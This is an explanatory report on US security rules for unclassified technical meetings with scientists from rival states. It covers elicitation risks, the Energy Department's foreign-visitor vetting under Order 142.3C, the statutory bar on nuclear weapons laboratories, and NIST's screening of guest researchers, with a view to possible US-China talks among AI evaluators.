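# Security Protocols for Technical Meetings with Scientists from Rival States

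## What are these security protocols meant to prevent?

Security protocols for technical meetings are the rules under which US government scientists discuss unclassified work with scientists from a rival state. They cover who may attend, which subjects participants may raise, what devices they may carry and whom security officers question afterwards. The Energy Department has long had such protocols because its laboratories design American nuclear weapons and also do much civilian research with foreign partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, has separate rules. NIST's rules would matter if American and Chinese evaluators of AI models met under the Super Intelligence Dialogue, the US name for the talks on AI risk that the two governments announced in September 2026.

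These protocols concern meetings like one in 1994, when five Russian citizens came to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, for a three-day visit on how to account for nuclear materials and guard them. The visit was unclassified. *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, lists it among 72 visits that the laboratories themselves had identified as involving a sensitive subject. A sensitive subject is an unclassified topic that needs review before a foreign visitor may have access to it. GAO did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing over the visit.

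A delegation like that one could still take home information from five sources: what the Americans say, what the visitors see, what someone copies from a device or network, what the visitors learn about the people in the room, and what an analyst can infer by combining many harmless facts.

### What the Americans say

Some disclosures are plain slips. The security agencies worry more about conversational elicitation, which the FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines as collecting information that is not readily available without raising suspicion that anyone is after specific facts. (The adjective keeps it apart from capability elicitation, the methods by which AI evaluators bring out the most a model can do in a test.)

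An invented exchange, set at a meeting like the one in Los Alamos, shows how it works. Over coffee, a visitor remarks that a full count of a vault this size must take a month, perhaps two. "Nearer three weeks," says the American. The visitor doubts that any laboratory has the staff for that. "We borrow a second team from the other site," the American replies. The visitor then changes the subject to restaurants in Santa Fe.

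The visitor never asked directly about the vault but learned a duration and a staffing arrangement. The opening remark is an example of bracketing, in which the speaker offers a high and a low figure and the listener supplies the true one. The term appears in *Elicitation* (2021), published by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at defence contractors. The doubtful look is feigned incredulity, one of 21 techniques in an FBI brochure preserved in cyberwar.nl's *FBI web page and brochure on elicitation techniques (copied from FBI.gov)* (2015). The visitor then turned to restaurants because a skilled collector steers the talk back to general matters, so that the useful moment does not stand out in the other person's memory.

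Scientists are good targets for elicitation because their profession rewards them for correcting errors and explaining things to people who seem not to know. DCSA notes that collectors often feign ignorance in academic settings for that reason, and that they also send cleared employees papers to review, hoping the reviewer will draw on sensitive work to correct them. Most conversation at any conference consists of guesses, corrections and follow-up questions, so nobody can reliably tell a collector from an honest scientist in one exchange. The advice therefore does not depend on identifying collectors. The FBI (2011) told travellers to prepare talking points and not to get into conversation alone. An American who had decided beforehand that inventory times were off limits could have pointed the visitor to a published paper or asked why he wanted to know.

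### What the visitors see, and what someone copies

In the 1990s, most foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories worked in areas that had no classified work but might contain sensitive unclassified information. Some had unescorted access around the clock. GAO found that one laboratory had left several boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway open to foreign visitors, and that another had put classified information in a newsletter it sent to 11 foreign nationals. Neither lapse was proven to have led to theft, but a visitor could have exploited either without any skill.

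Copying usually starts with a small request. The leaflet *Foreign Collection Methods* lists visitors who ask to use the local network or want unrestricted access to the building among its indicators of collection. In advice to hosts from about 2013, the Department of Energy warned that collectors look for sensitive projects on unclassified networks. It told hosts to monitor visitors' computer access and to check the contents of parcels before helping to post them abroad.

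The risk grows when the Americans travel. Many countries can intercept voice, mobile, data and video traffic, according to the leaflet *Foreign Travel Vulnerability*, and an everyday laptop holds years of correspondence unrelated to the meeting. These risks are the reason to carry a clean device, a laptop or phone that holds only what the trip requires and that technicians inspect or wipe afterwards.

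### What the visitors learn about people

The other side can also learn from a meeting who works on what, who is influential and who is unhappy. After a 1998 presidential directive, the Department of Energy wrote guidance for its staff describing the steps that virtually every intelligence service follows: spotting a useful person, assessing, cultivating, recruiting and handling that person, and finally ending the relationship. A scientific symposium is a convenient place for spotting, and the later steps can happen over years, by email or at other conferences.

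Recruitment may matter more than anything a delegation hears during a three-day meeting. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study of Chinese economic espionage for the think tank ITIF, ranks insiders as the most damaging channel. Counterintelligence professionals told GAO that repeated and long-term contact creates relationships that a foreign country can use. However, Department of Energy guidance acknowledges that most espionage cases have involved Americans who volunteered. Volunteers do not need a technical meeting to make contact with a foreign government.

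### What harmless facts add up to

Suppose one visitor learns that a full count of the items in a vault takes three weeks. A colleague hears at another laboratory how many people do the counting, and a third finds in a published paper how many items one person can check in a day. None of these facts is secret, but multiplying them gives an estimate of how much material the vault holds, which may well be secret.

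Energy Department assessments at various laboratories in 1984 and 1985 concluded that an outsider could derive information on classified programmes from unclassified data or from watching activity on site, according to GAO's *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988). No scientist breaks a rule when this happens, and none of them knows everything the outsider has learned. Only someone who reads the reports from every meeting has a chance of noticing the pattern. This is a good part of the reason for debriefing people who believe they have nothing to report.

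The frequency of espionage attempts is hard to establish. *GAO: Energy must better guard travelers' data* (Route Fifty, 2000) reported that GAO had counted 75 documented attempts in about 1,500 trips by laboratory staff to sensitive countries since 1995, or about one for every twenty trips. The figure is inexact because the laboratories recorded attempts in different ways, and it covers only attempts that somebody noticed.

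### Classified, controlled and public information

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if it gets out, and only people with a clearance and a need for it may see it. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, requires the Energy Department to control nuclear weapons data and bars their release to foreign countries unless the President authorises it.

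Controlled unclassified information is unclassified government information that law or policy still protects. Examples at the laboratories include export-controlled technical data, companies' proprietary data, personal records and some information about nuclear facilities.

Public information is whatever the government or the scientists have published or may freely release.

Unclassified information includes both public information and controlled information, so someone can disclose legally protected information in a meeting that stays entirely unclassified. The Department of Energy told hosts that foreign intelligence services often target unclassified information because it is easier to get and may not be available in their own countries.

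There is also disagreement about how far protection should extend into openly published science. The standard example is inertial confinement fusion, which uses lasers or similar means to compress fuel until it fuses. It has energy uses and is also relevant to nuclear weapons testing. Laboratory managers told GAO that researchers all over the world publish on the subject and that the managers generally treated it as not sensitive. The Energy Department's export-control officials replied that the laboratories were reading the criteria too narrowly, because a subject's sensitivity often depends on which country hears about it and how advanced that country's own research is. Both positions are reasonable, but the second means that the same talk can be harmless with one audience and a problem with another.

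### Who decides what

No single body approves such a meeting as a whole.

The Energy Department's current access order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), lets managers, often the laboratory director, decide who may enter the department's sites or use its information and technology. The department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence advises them on the risk from foreign intelligence services. It also arranges indices checks, which are searches of US intelligence and law-enforcement records for information about a named visitor. Its officers brief and debrief hosts, the employees responsible for a visitor's conduct. The office has strong influence but does not make the final decision. If its officers and the managers cannot agree, the dispute goes to higher officials, and ultimately to an under secretary.

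The Department of Commerce's *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021) sets out the department's access rules. Because NIST is part of the department, the rules would also cover visitors to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body within NIST. The rules exempt foreign officials of ambassadorial or vice-ministerial rank and above who come for high-level policy dialogue, but that exemption would not cover a working scientist in the same delegation.

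The FBI supplies records for the indices check and conducts investigations. A statute on the weapons laboratories, *50 USC 2652*, defined the check as a review of information from the heads of the CIA and the FBI. When GAO examined the laboratories in 1997, their counterintelligence officers ran no surveillance and referred worrying cases to the FBI.

The State Department decides whether a visitor gets a visa. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on export licences for most controlled commercial and dual-use technology, and it treats some conversations inside the United States as exports. A visitor with a visa still needs the laboratory's approval to enter, and that approval does not replace an export licence.

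The table sets the main measures against the routes.

| Route of loss | Typical case | Measures aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| What the Americans say | An American corrects a visitor's wrong guess | Topic limits; pre-briefing on conversational elicitation; an export licence if the agenda needs controlled technology |
| What the visitors see | Documents or equipment in a corridor | Technology control plan (written arrangements for keeping controlled items from people without authorisation); escorts |
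| What someone copies | A visitor asks to join the network; a foreign service searches a laptop abroad | Clean devices; no network access for visitors |
| What visitors learn about people | Questions about a colleague's job, money or grievances | Vetting of visitors, including indices checks; pre-briefing and debriefing |
| What harmless facts add up to | Several visitors collect one figure each | Topic limits that take earlier meetings into account; debriefing |

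Protection is weakest in the last row of the table, because an export licence covers particular technology and an indices check covers one person, so neither helps much against information that builds up across several meetings. Vetting also does less than its place in the table might suggest. Energy officials told GAO that they rarely refused a visitor because of what a check turned up. They used the results to tighten escorts, shorten the visit, or restrict the buildings and subjects, so the checks mainly helped them decide how strictly to apply the other measures.

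### What the meetings are worth

The three weapons laboratories received about 7,000 unclassified foreign visits in 1996, and the Energy Department encouraged them. GAO reported that the department wanted access to other countries' scientific advances, lower research costs and the use of visitors' skills. Meetings with scientists from a rival state also let American scientists find out what their counterparts are working on and how good they are. The Department of Energy guidance barred its counterintelligence office from tasking employees to gather information about foreign personnel or capabilities, although employees could share what they happened to learn. The Los Alamos visit was valuable apart from any intelligence it produced, because the United States is safer if Russia guards its plutonium well.

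Refusing such meetings gives up these gains, and slow vetting gives up some of them. Laboratory officials told GAO that backlogs in background checks had forced them to cancel some visits. At a Finance Committee hearing in June 2019, Senator Ron Wyden said that cutting off communication with foreign scientists can do more harm than good, and that it would be a major mistake to target Americans descended from recent immigrants (quoted in *Red Scare 2.0*, 2019). That is a political judgement, and he did not quantify the harm.

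Nobody has a common scale for comparing the benefits of a visit with its risks. Department of Energy advice from about 2013 left it to hosts to make sure, before inviting anyone, that the benefits outweighed the risks. Hosts can usually judge the scientific value of a visit, but the department's export-control officials had told GAO that hosts are in no position to know what the visitor's country still lacks.

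## How does the Energy Department decide which foreign scientists may enter its laboratories?

A host at an Energy Department laboratory submits a request to admit a foreign scientist, and another official approves or refuses it, because hosts cannot know what a visitor's country still lacks. The current procedure is in DOE Order 142.3C, which the department issued on 31 March 2026 to replace a 2021 order. The order applies to anyone who is not a US citizen or national, including permanent residents, but not to dual citizens who hold US citizenship.

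The vetting had begun to change by December 2025, when Jefferson Lab (2025), a physics laboratory in Virginia, told its users about changes affecting certain foreign nationals. Contractors run almost all of the department's 17 national laboratories, and Order 142.3C binds a contractor only once its contract includes it. At Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, the order's effective date is 2 April 2026, according to the list of orders in its contract, *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. The department revised or cancelled about 58 directives that August, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026), but Fermilab's list, which includes changes dated 18 August, still contains Order 142.3C.

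Under the order, access includes remote use of the department's information or technology as well as physical entry. Technology can be spoken as well as written, so a video call with a foreign scientist can need approval.

### The request

In a hypothetical case, Berkeley Lab, a civilian laboratory in California, wants to invite Lin, a statistician at a state research institute in Beijing, to a three-day unclassified workshop on testing AI models. Her host must submit a request stating what information or technology she will have access to, whether any of it involves a sensitive subject, which areas she will enter and on which dates. The request must also justify the visit and name the departmental programme it serves.

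China is a country of risk, so Lin also fills in a questionnaire. She lists her jobs over the past ten years, without gaps, and the journals she reviewed papers for in that time, as well as all her degrees, patents and published papers with their co-authors. She discloses any money she received from a country-of-risk government in the last seven years, including through a talent programme (a state scheme for recruiting scientists), and whether she has ever served in such a government's military, intelligence or security services. She also names close relatives who work for one. Counterintelligence officers can compare much of this with public records, and the laboratory may refuse or remove a visitor who deliberately left something out.

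The questionnaire also covers people who are not Chinese citizens, because the order defines a national of a country of risk as anyone who was born there, holds its citizenship, or works for or represents an organisation based there. A Canadian born in Shanghai and an Italian employed by a university in Beijing both fall into this category. Someone with ties to several countries is subject to the strictest rules that apply to any of them.

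All of this goes into FACTS, the Foreign Access Central Tracking System, a database that only US citizens may use. The approving official must record a decision there by the first day of the visit, and the laboratory has 15 days after the last day to record whether the visit took place. Because all the laboratories use the same database, an analyst could see that one institute had sent people to three laboratories in a year, which no single host would notice. During a longer stay, if the laboratory learns something new and relevant about a visitor, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access.

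### The indices check

Entering the request in FACTS also starts the indices check, and the order recommends entering it at least 45 days before the visit. Lin cannot begin her visit until the check is complete, whatever the subject of the workshop, because the order requires this for every national of a country of risk. The result is valid for two years, so she could return within that time without a new check.

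The current statute for the weapons laboratories, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*, names the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the FBI as the sources of the records. Congress added a nonbinding opinion that the agencies should finish within 15 days, but the 45 days in the order suggest that they often take longer.

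Such a check can show only what American agencies already know. It would not flag a scientist with no record, or one whom an intelligence service approached after she accepted the invitation.

When a check is running late, the approving official may ask for a counterintelligence consultation, in which an officer assesses the request without the completed check. The senior counterintelligence officer and the head of the department's field office, which oversees the laboratory's contractor, must both agree that the circumstances are exceptional or urgent. The order bars consultations for job applicants, and laboratories may not use them as a routine alternative to checks. If Lin's subject were restricted in the Risk Matrix, officials could not use a consultation until 60 days after her request entered FACTS. That is 15 days longer than the recommended lead time for the check itself, so in restricted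 subjects a consultation cannot speed up an urgent visit and is useful only when the check is late.

### The Risk Matrix and enhanced vetting

The laboratory must also compare each request with the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, the department's list of critical and emerging research that classification and export rules do not already protect. If nothing in Lin's workshop is on the list as restricted, her request continues by the ordinary route. If something is, it needs four more steps:

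1. The head of the field office must agree to take the request further. Without that agreement, the request ends there.
2. The applicants must explain in writing how the visit benefits the United States.
3. The Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence carries out enhanced vetting, a deeper background check that uses the questionnaire and involves the intelligence agencies.
4. The headquarters officials responsible for the programme and for the laboratory give their views, and an under secretary or a delegate decides.

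A three-day workshop could need an under secretary's approval. Some hosts will probably drop a restricted topic to avoid the wait, so the matrix can affect the agenda even when no visitor is refused.

User facilities are shared instruments, such as X-ray sources, that outside scientists book for their own experiments. At laboratories outside the weapons complex, research under a user agreement at most of these facilities is exempt from matrix review, although a Chinese scientist still needs a completed indices check. Chinese nationals used the facilities more than 5,000 times in fiscal 2025, in person or remotely, according to departmental data quoted in a letter from two senators (reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*). The figure counts uses, so the number of people may be much smaller.

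### Who approves, and who settles a dispute

The head of the field office formally holds the power to approve visitors and may delegate it to the laboratory's director. The director may delegate it to other US citizens on the staff, who cannot delegate it further, but the director remains accountable for their decisions. Approval can last at most two years for someone like Lin and four years for visitors from countries about which the department has no special concern.

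Counterintelligence officers must advise on every request from a national of a country of risk before anyone approves it. They also consult a list of foreign organisations that the department considers an intelligence collection risk, so they consider the scientist's institute as well as the scientist.

If the director wants to admit her but the officer thinks the risk is too high, the head of the field office decides in coordination with the officer and may attach conditions. If the field office head also disagrees with the officer, the case goes to the headquarters official responsible for the laboratory, usually an assistant secretary or someone of similar rank, who works with the Director of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. If those two cannot agree, an under secretary makes the final decision.

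If an officer objects, someone further from the laboratory therefore has to take responsibility for the visit. Everyone who makes a decision in this process also has some role in managing the research. This suits a department that exists partly to do science, but it would worry anyone who thinks managers underestimate the risk of espionage.

### The bar at the weapons laboratories

Nobody in that chain can admit Lin to a non-public part of a nuclear weapons laboratory. The 2018 edition of the U.S. Code required only a background review for visitors from sensitive countries. Congress added the bar in section 3112 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. It took effect on 15 April 2025 and is now section 6222 of title 10.

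It applies to any citizen or agent of a covered foreign nation, meaning China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. An agent can hold any citizenship. The bar covers facilities, or parts of them, that directly support the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, at three types of site:

- the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia
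- the plants that produce nuclear weapons
- sites that directly support nuclear propulsion for the Navy

Congress imposed an earlier ban in November 1999, barring citizens of a longer list of sensitive countries from visiting the three laboratories until the law lapsed the following October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000). That law also prohibited contact with laboratory scientists and use of the laboratories' computers, including unclassified ones. The present ban restricts entry to sites but does not forbid contact elsewhere.

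The Energy Secretary, acting through the NNSA Administrator, can waive the bar for an individual. At least 30 days before the visit, the Secretary must certify to Congress that:

- admitting the person is in the national security interest of the United States
- the visitor will learn no classified data and no restricted data, the legal term for nuclear weapons data
- the department has consulted other relevant agencies on how to reduce the risk
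- the background review found no previously unreported link to the military or intelligence organisations of a covered foreign nation

The certification about military and intelligence links covers only unreported ones. A Chinese physicist who listed ten years at a military institute could therefore still receive a waiver, but not if the list left out a single year there.

The Secretary has to certify the result of the background review, so the review must be finished first. The recommended 45 days for the review plus the 30 days' notice come to about 75 days, not counting the time the Secretary's staff needs to prepare the case. A counterintelligence consultation would not shorten this, because the statute requires a completed review before the Secretary can admit anyone from a covered foreign nation or a sensitive country to the non-public areas.

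The statute also lets the department admit some people without a waiver, including US citizens, permanent residents and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material. The same applies to people taking part in exchanges on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism, if a treaty or another legally binding agreement provides for the exchange. A diplomatic announcement alone would not qualify a workshop on testing AI models. The workshop would need a binding agreement and a subject that counted as nonproliferation, such as AI models that help people make biological weapons.

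### How absolute is the "absolute prohibition"?

Order 142.3C calls the bar an "absolute prohibition," but its next paragraph explains how the Secretary can waive it. The phrase makes sense as an instruction to laboratories, because no director or under secretary may admit a visitor covered by the bar through the ordinary procedure. It is misleading as a description of the law, and the order's wording departs from the statute in several places.

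| | Statute | Order 142.3C |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a weapons laboratory | Non-public parts that directly support NNSA's work | Any facility, except areas open to the public |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence | Exempt from the bar | Not mentioned as an exception |
| IAEA inspections | Exempt from the bar | Exempt from the whole order |
| Exchanges on nonproliferation under a binding agreement | Exempt from the bar | Exemption covers remote exchanges only |
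| Waiver | Four certifications, 30 days ahead | One certification, that the visit is in the national security interest; no deadline given |

The difference in area could matter most for scientists. Ambrose (2024), in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*, reported that the act's explanatory statement allows the department to partition facilities used for both weapons work and basic research. The statement's example is the National Ignition Facility, the giant laser at Livermore used for fusion experiments. A Chinese physicist might lawfully enter one part of the building but not another, while someone reading only the order would conclude that the whole facility was closed to her.

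The statute allows the department to be stricter, because the exceptions leave it free to admit people but do not require it to. It is not clear that the department meant to be stricter. Its order cites the statute as the source of the prohibition, so laboratory lawyers could reasonably conclude that the statute's exceptions apply to the order too. A cautious laboratory would probably ask headquarters before admitting a Chinese citizen with a green card.

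Under the statute's text, the restrictions do not apply to nationals of the four countries who might conduct IAEA inspections, although The Washington Times (2025) reported that they did.

### Exemptions that matter for diplomacy

The order does not apply to unclassified events and activities outside the United States and its territories. It also exempts public events, on or off the department's sites, but only if they are held in a place open to the public, anyone can attend, and the organisers present only information that the department could release to everyone. A closed workshop of 20 specialists would not be exempt, unlike a lecture in a public auditorium.

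Published information is also exempt, as is information that scientists have documented they will publish and share widely, provided the subject is not sensitive. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the previous order, explains that there is no need to limit access to something already available to everyone. A host can therefore email Lin a published paper or discuss it with her by video without a request in FACTS, but she would still need approval to enter the site.

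Large scientific collaborations have their own exemption. Foreign scientists may receive project information without individual approval if their country formally belongs to a project, such as the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, that the department sponsors under an international agreement. The exemption covers only information that the project generates and the participants have agreed to share. A joint US–Chinese project on evaluation methods could in principle follow the same pattern, but the two governments would first have to write the agreement.

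High-level protocol visits are meant for senior diplomacy. The Secretary, Deputy Secretary, under secretaries and other senior officials may receive representatives of foreign governments in headquarters buildings for one day, and they may suspend the advance reviews. The department records the visitors in FACTS within one working day after the visit. These visits do little for working scientists because they exclude laboratories and cannot last more than a day.

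The broad approval might be more useful to scientists. An under secretary may clear a whole category of country-of-risk requests in restricted areas, such as those under a government-to-government agreement, if this is consistent with National Security Council policy guidance. If the United States and China signed an agreement on testing AI models, an under secretary could use a broad approval so that Berkeley Lab would not have to justify each visitor separately. The indices check would presumably remain, since the order requires it for every national of a country of risk, and a broad approval could not lift the statutory bar at Livermore.

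None of these exemptions releases the Americans from export controls or from the rules on classified and controlled information.

### The visa

Even with the laboratory's approval, Lin cannot travel until the State Department gives her a visa. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, a consular officer must refuse anyone the officer has reasonable grounds to believe is coming to break the laws against exporting technology or sensitive information. If an application raises that concern, the officer can ask Washington for a security advisory opinion, and the State Department then consults other agencies. This review became known as Visas Mantis when it concerned sensitive technology.

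The laboratory must see proof of a visitor's lawful immigration status, which has to stay valid for as long as the access lasts. The order makes an exception for Canadians and for short visits under the Visa Waiver Program, but China is not in that program. The order does not coordinate the timing of the visa review and the indices check, and Lin will miss the workshop if either finishes late, so she and her host have to start both early.

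### One scientist, three venues

Suppose three hosts offer to hold the same workshop with the same slides, one at Livermore, one at Berkeley, and one in a Geneva hotel.

| | Livermore | Berkeley | Hotel in Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory bar on Lin | Yes, outside public areas | No | No |
| Who must approve her attendance | The Energy Secretary, through a waiver, then the laboratory | The laboratory's director or a delegate; an under secretary if the subject is restricted | Nobody, under the order |
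| Checks on her under the order | Indices check and, for a restricted subject, enhanced vetting | Indices check and, for a restricted subject, enhanced vetting | None |
| Notice needed | About 75 days at the least | About 45 days, probably more for a restricted subject | None |
| US visa | Yes | Yes | No |

At Livermore, the host could avoid the waiver by moving the workshop to an area open to the public, but the laboratory would have to consider who might overhear it. The department could also decide that a particular building does not directly support NNSA's work and therefore falls outside the statute. Given the order's wording, the host would want that decision in writing.

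At Berkeley, the request follows the ordinary steps. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* tells staff that non-citizens who will have access to sensitive subjects must be reviewed before starting work, so the description of the workshop matters a good deal. If the organisers limit the talks to statistical methods they intend to publish, most of the extra steps no longer apply.

If the meeting were in Geneva, the same Livermore staff could give the same talks, and the order would not apply to Lin. The department would still use its list of sensitive countries to review the Americans' official travel, and the limits on what they may disclose would still apply. But nobody would have to search US intelligence records for Lin's name, and foreign intelligence services could more easily get at the Americans and their laptops.

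The order thus protects places much more than conversations. This is reasonable if the main danger is a visitor who looks around, uses a network or stays long enough to make useful contacts. It makes less sense if the danger is what the Americans say, because a careless remark reveals as much in a hotel as in a laboratory.

### Should the bar cover every laboratory?

Congress considered a wider bar in 2024. Ambrose reported that Senator Marco Rubio had proposed one covering all the national laboratories. The final act dropped the proposal and instead updated the screening of foreign visitors at all 17 laboratories.

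In March 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and five Republican colleagues proposed a wider bar in the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act* (2025), or GATE Act. Under the bill, scientists from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba would need a waiver to visit or work in any national laboratory, according to Cotton's office in *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025). Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on 13 August 2026, and AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.

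Under a July draft of the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), the ban would apply from the day of enactment and end the access of people already approved. It would cover information and technology as well as premises, so remote users would lose access too. Permanent residents would be exempt, but the draft makes no exception for IAEA inspectors, treaty-based exchanges or areas open to the public.

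To issue a waiver under the GATE Act, the Energy Secretary would consult the department's counterintelligence director and a senior FBI official, and certify that the benefits to the United States outweigh the security and economic risks. The Secretary would notify six congressional committees within 30 days after issuing the waiver. This would be quicker than the notice required by present law for the weapons laboratories, which must reach Congress 30 days before the visit.

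In the June 2026 letter supporting the ban, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee cited departmental figures for fiscal 2025 of about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 employees. They called this a systemic exposure of the laboratories. An earlier letter from 11 senators, described in The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, argued that better vetting cannot solve the problem. The senators wrote that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people abroad, and that the department cannot vet so many applicants while China hides their ties to the Communist Party.

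The figures show how many Chinese nationals have access, not how much information has been lost. The argument about compulsion is harder to answer. An indices check covers only a scientist's past, so it cannot detect pressure that begins after the scientist arrives. If such pressure is common, a ban would prevent losses that the present procedure would miss. But many of these people do unclassified research they intend to publish, and a ban would treat them the same as someone working in a restricted area.

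In June 2024, the Biden administration opposed a visitor ban that the House was considering for the weapons laboratories. According to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors goes too far* (2024), the White House argued that existing screening already looked for threats and kept protected information from leaving. It also warned that the ban would severely limit work with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

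The final act's exception for nonproliferation exchanges partly answers that objection, but it does not help informal technical talks, which often come before any binding agreement. The GATE draft would leave such talks to individual waivers at every laboratory. Since the draft does not clearly cover meetings abroad, it might just move short technical meetings to places like the Geneva hotel. It would affect Chinese employees and long-term researchers much more, because they have to do their work at the laboratories.

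As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had passed the GATE Act. In June, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, blamed Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking it. The House version went to the science committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

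Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will control the committees next year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Lee's account of the opposition is right, a separate bill will then be harder to pass. The annual defence bill is the more likely route, since Congress used it to pass the existing bar. Negotiators were still working on the fiscal 2027 version in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, so a provision on laboratory access could still become law as part of it. Neither the existing bar nor the GATE Act would apply to NIST.

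## How does NIST screen foreign researchers?

Under the Commerce Department's access rules, a small team of scientists and security specialists at NIST reviews each foreign researcher who wants to work there. Its decisions matter for technical meetings because CAISI's staff would be obvious candidates to meet Chinese evaluators.

Guest researchers do much of NIST's work. The agency develops measurement methods and standards that laboratories and companies in many countries share, and it sells certified samples of materials such as cast iron and peanut butter for checking instruments. GAO's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2023) reported that NIST had hosted an average of about 800 foreign and 1,700 American guest researchers a year since 2013, alongside nearly 1,400 researchers on its own staff. NIST also works with outside organisations on AI. In 2023 it formed a consortium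 of more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, and it has since renamed the group and invited new members, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*.

### From application to arrival

NIST calls its guest researchers associates. Foreign associates are neither US citizens nor NIST employees, though they may hold green cards, and they work at NIST for anywhere from weeks to years. NIST does not accept citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism unless they hold a green card. In May 2023 the list was Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, so Chinese and Russian citizens could apply.

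NIST's current review dates from January 2020 and starts with paperwork. The applicant discloses education, affiliations and any funding from outside the United States, and may not take money from a foreign government's talent programme unless NIST agrees. The host, whom NIST calls a sponsor, describes the project, how it would help NIST, how the host and applicant met, and whether the applicant would see export-controlled or proprietary information. The host also discloses their own outside funding, appointments and foreign collaborations, which could reveal a tie to the applicant's institution.

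The research security team then examines the case. According to *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to such reviews, the team can have five core members: a scientist who leads it and specialists in international affairs, export control, information security and counterintelligence. If the applicant comes from a country of concern, such as China, the host and the host's managers must meet with the team. For other applicants, the members usually review the documents separately.

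The team checks the government's list of parties under export restrictions, looks up the applicant's publications, and consults an Australian think tank's tracker of Chinese universities with military links. It also uses CITADEL, a platform that American intelligence and law-enforcement agencies share to screen foreign nationals seeking access to federal buildings or information.

The team rates the risk as low, medium or high. Its lead scientist then decides, on the members' advice, whether to accept the applicant, with or without conditions, or refuse. A refusal also goes to senior managers and lawyers for confirmation. NIST's security specialists advise the lead scientist, whereas at the Energy Department a counterintelligence officer who objects can send the decision to a higher official.

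The background check follows the team's review. Strouse and colleagues point out that this order can save money and recommend that guests get access only after passing the check.

After the guest arrives, the host must limit the guest's access to the data and rooms the project needs and report suspicious behaviour immediately. Hosts take counterintelligence training every year. NIST and the Commerce Department have no authority to investigate suspected threats, so they refer all of them to the FBI. The team reviews each guest again at least once a year, and sooner if the person's funding, employer, project or visa changes. An Energy Department approval can last two years for a Chinese national.

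### What GAO found

GAO found that NIST had reviewed about 1,900 foreign associates in fiscal years 2020 to 2022 and refused two, both of whom had worrying affiliations with foreign governments. NIST rated another ten, all Chinese citizens, as medium to high risk. It checked all ten in CITADEL and found nothing of concern, but took precautions in every case. The most common precaution was operations security training for the host and other staff, which does not directly restrict the guest.

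Two refusals in 1,900 could mean that hosts rarely propose unsuitable people, or that the team is reluctant to refuse them. The figures don't show which is true, or how many of the accepted guests passed on something they should not have.

GAO was more critical of how NIST treated American guests. They had to disclose their employer and education, but not foreign appointments, research funding or participation in talent programmes, and they had no research security review. GAO cited a former Harvard professor who was sentenced in April 2023 for lying to federal authorities about his ties to a Chinese talent programme. An American with similar ties could have joined a NIST project without any review by the security team.

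GAO made three recommendations:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy should issue its overdue guidelines on talent programmes. It did so in February 2024.
- NIST should collect fuller disclosures from American guests and review them. NIST agreed and planned to adapt the form it uses for foreigners, but in November 2024 GAO was still waiting for it to adopt the new form.
- NIST should evaluate its security training. Of 12 hosts whom GAO interviewed, four did not know the agency's rules on talent programmes. Commerce later found that training across the department was uneven and developed a new course, and NIST wrote a survey to collect feedback. GAO closed this recommendation as implemented.

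### The 2025 framework and its matrix

NIST published the first edition of its framework in August 2023 and revised it in November 2025. It uses the approach itself and offers the framework as guidance to universities, companies and other agencies.

Strouse and colleagues call NIST's approach "risk-balanced." Reviewers compare the benefit to the institution's mission with the risk to national security, the economy and intellectual property. A host's wish for extra help does not count as a benefit. Reviewers combine several sources because relying on a single favourite tool can raise false alarms or miss real problems. Strouse and colleagues also warn that excessive restrictions can cause the United States to lose research leadership and influence over standards.

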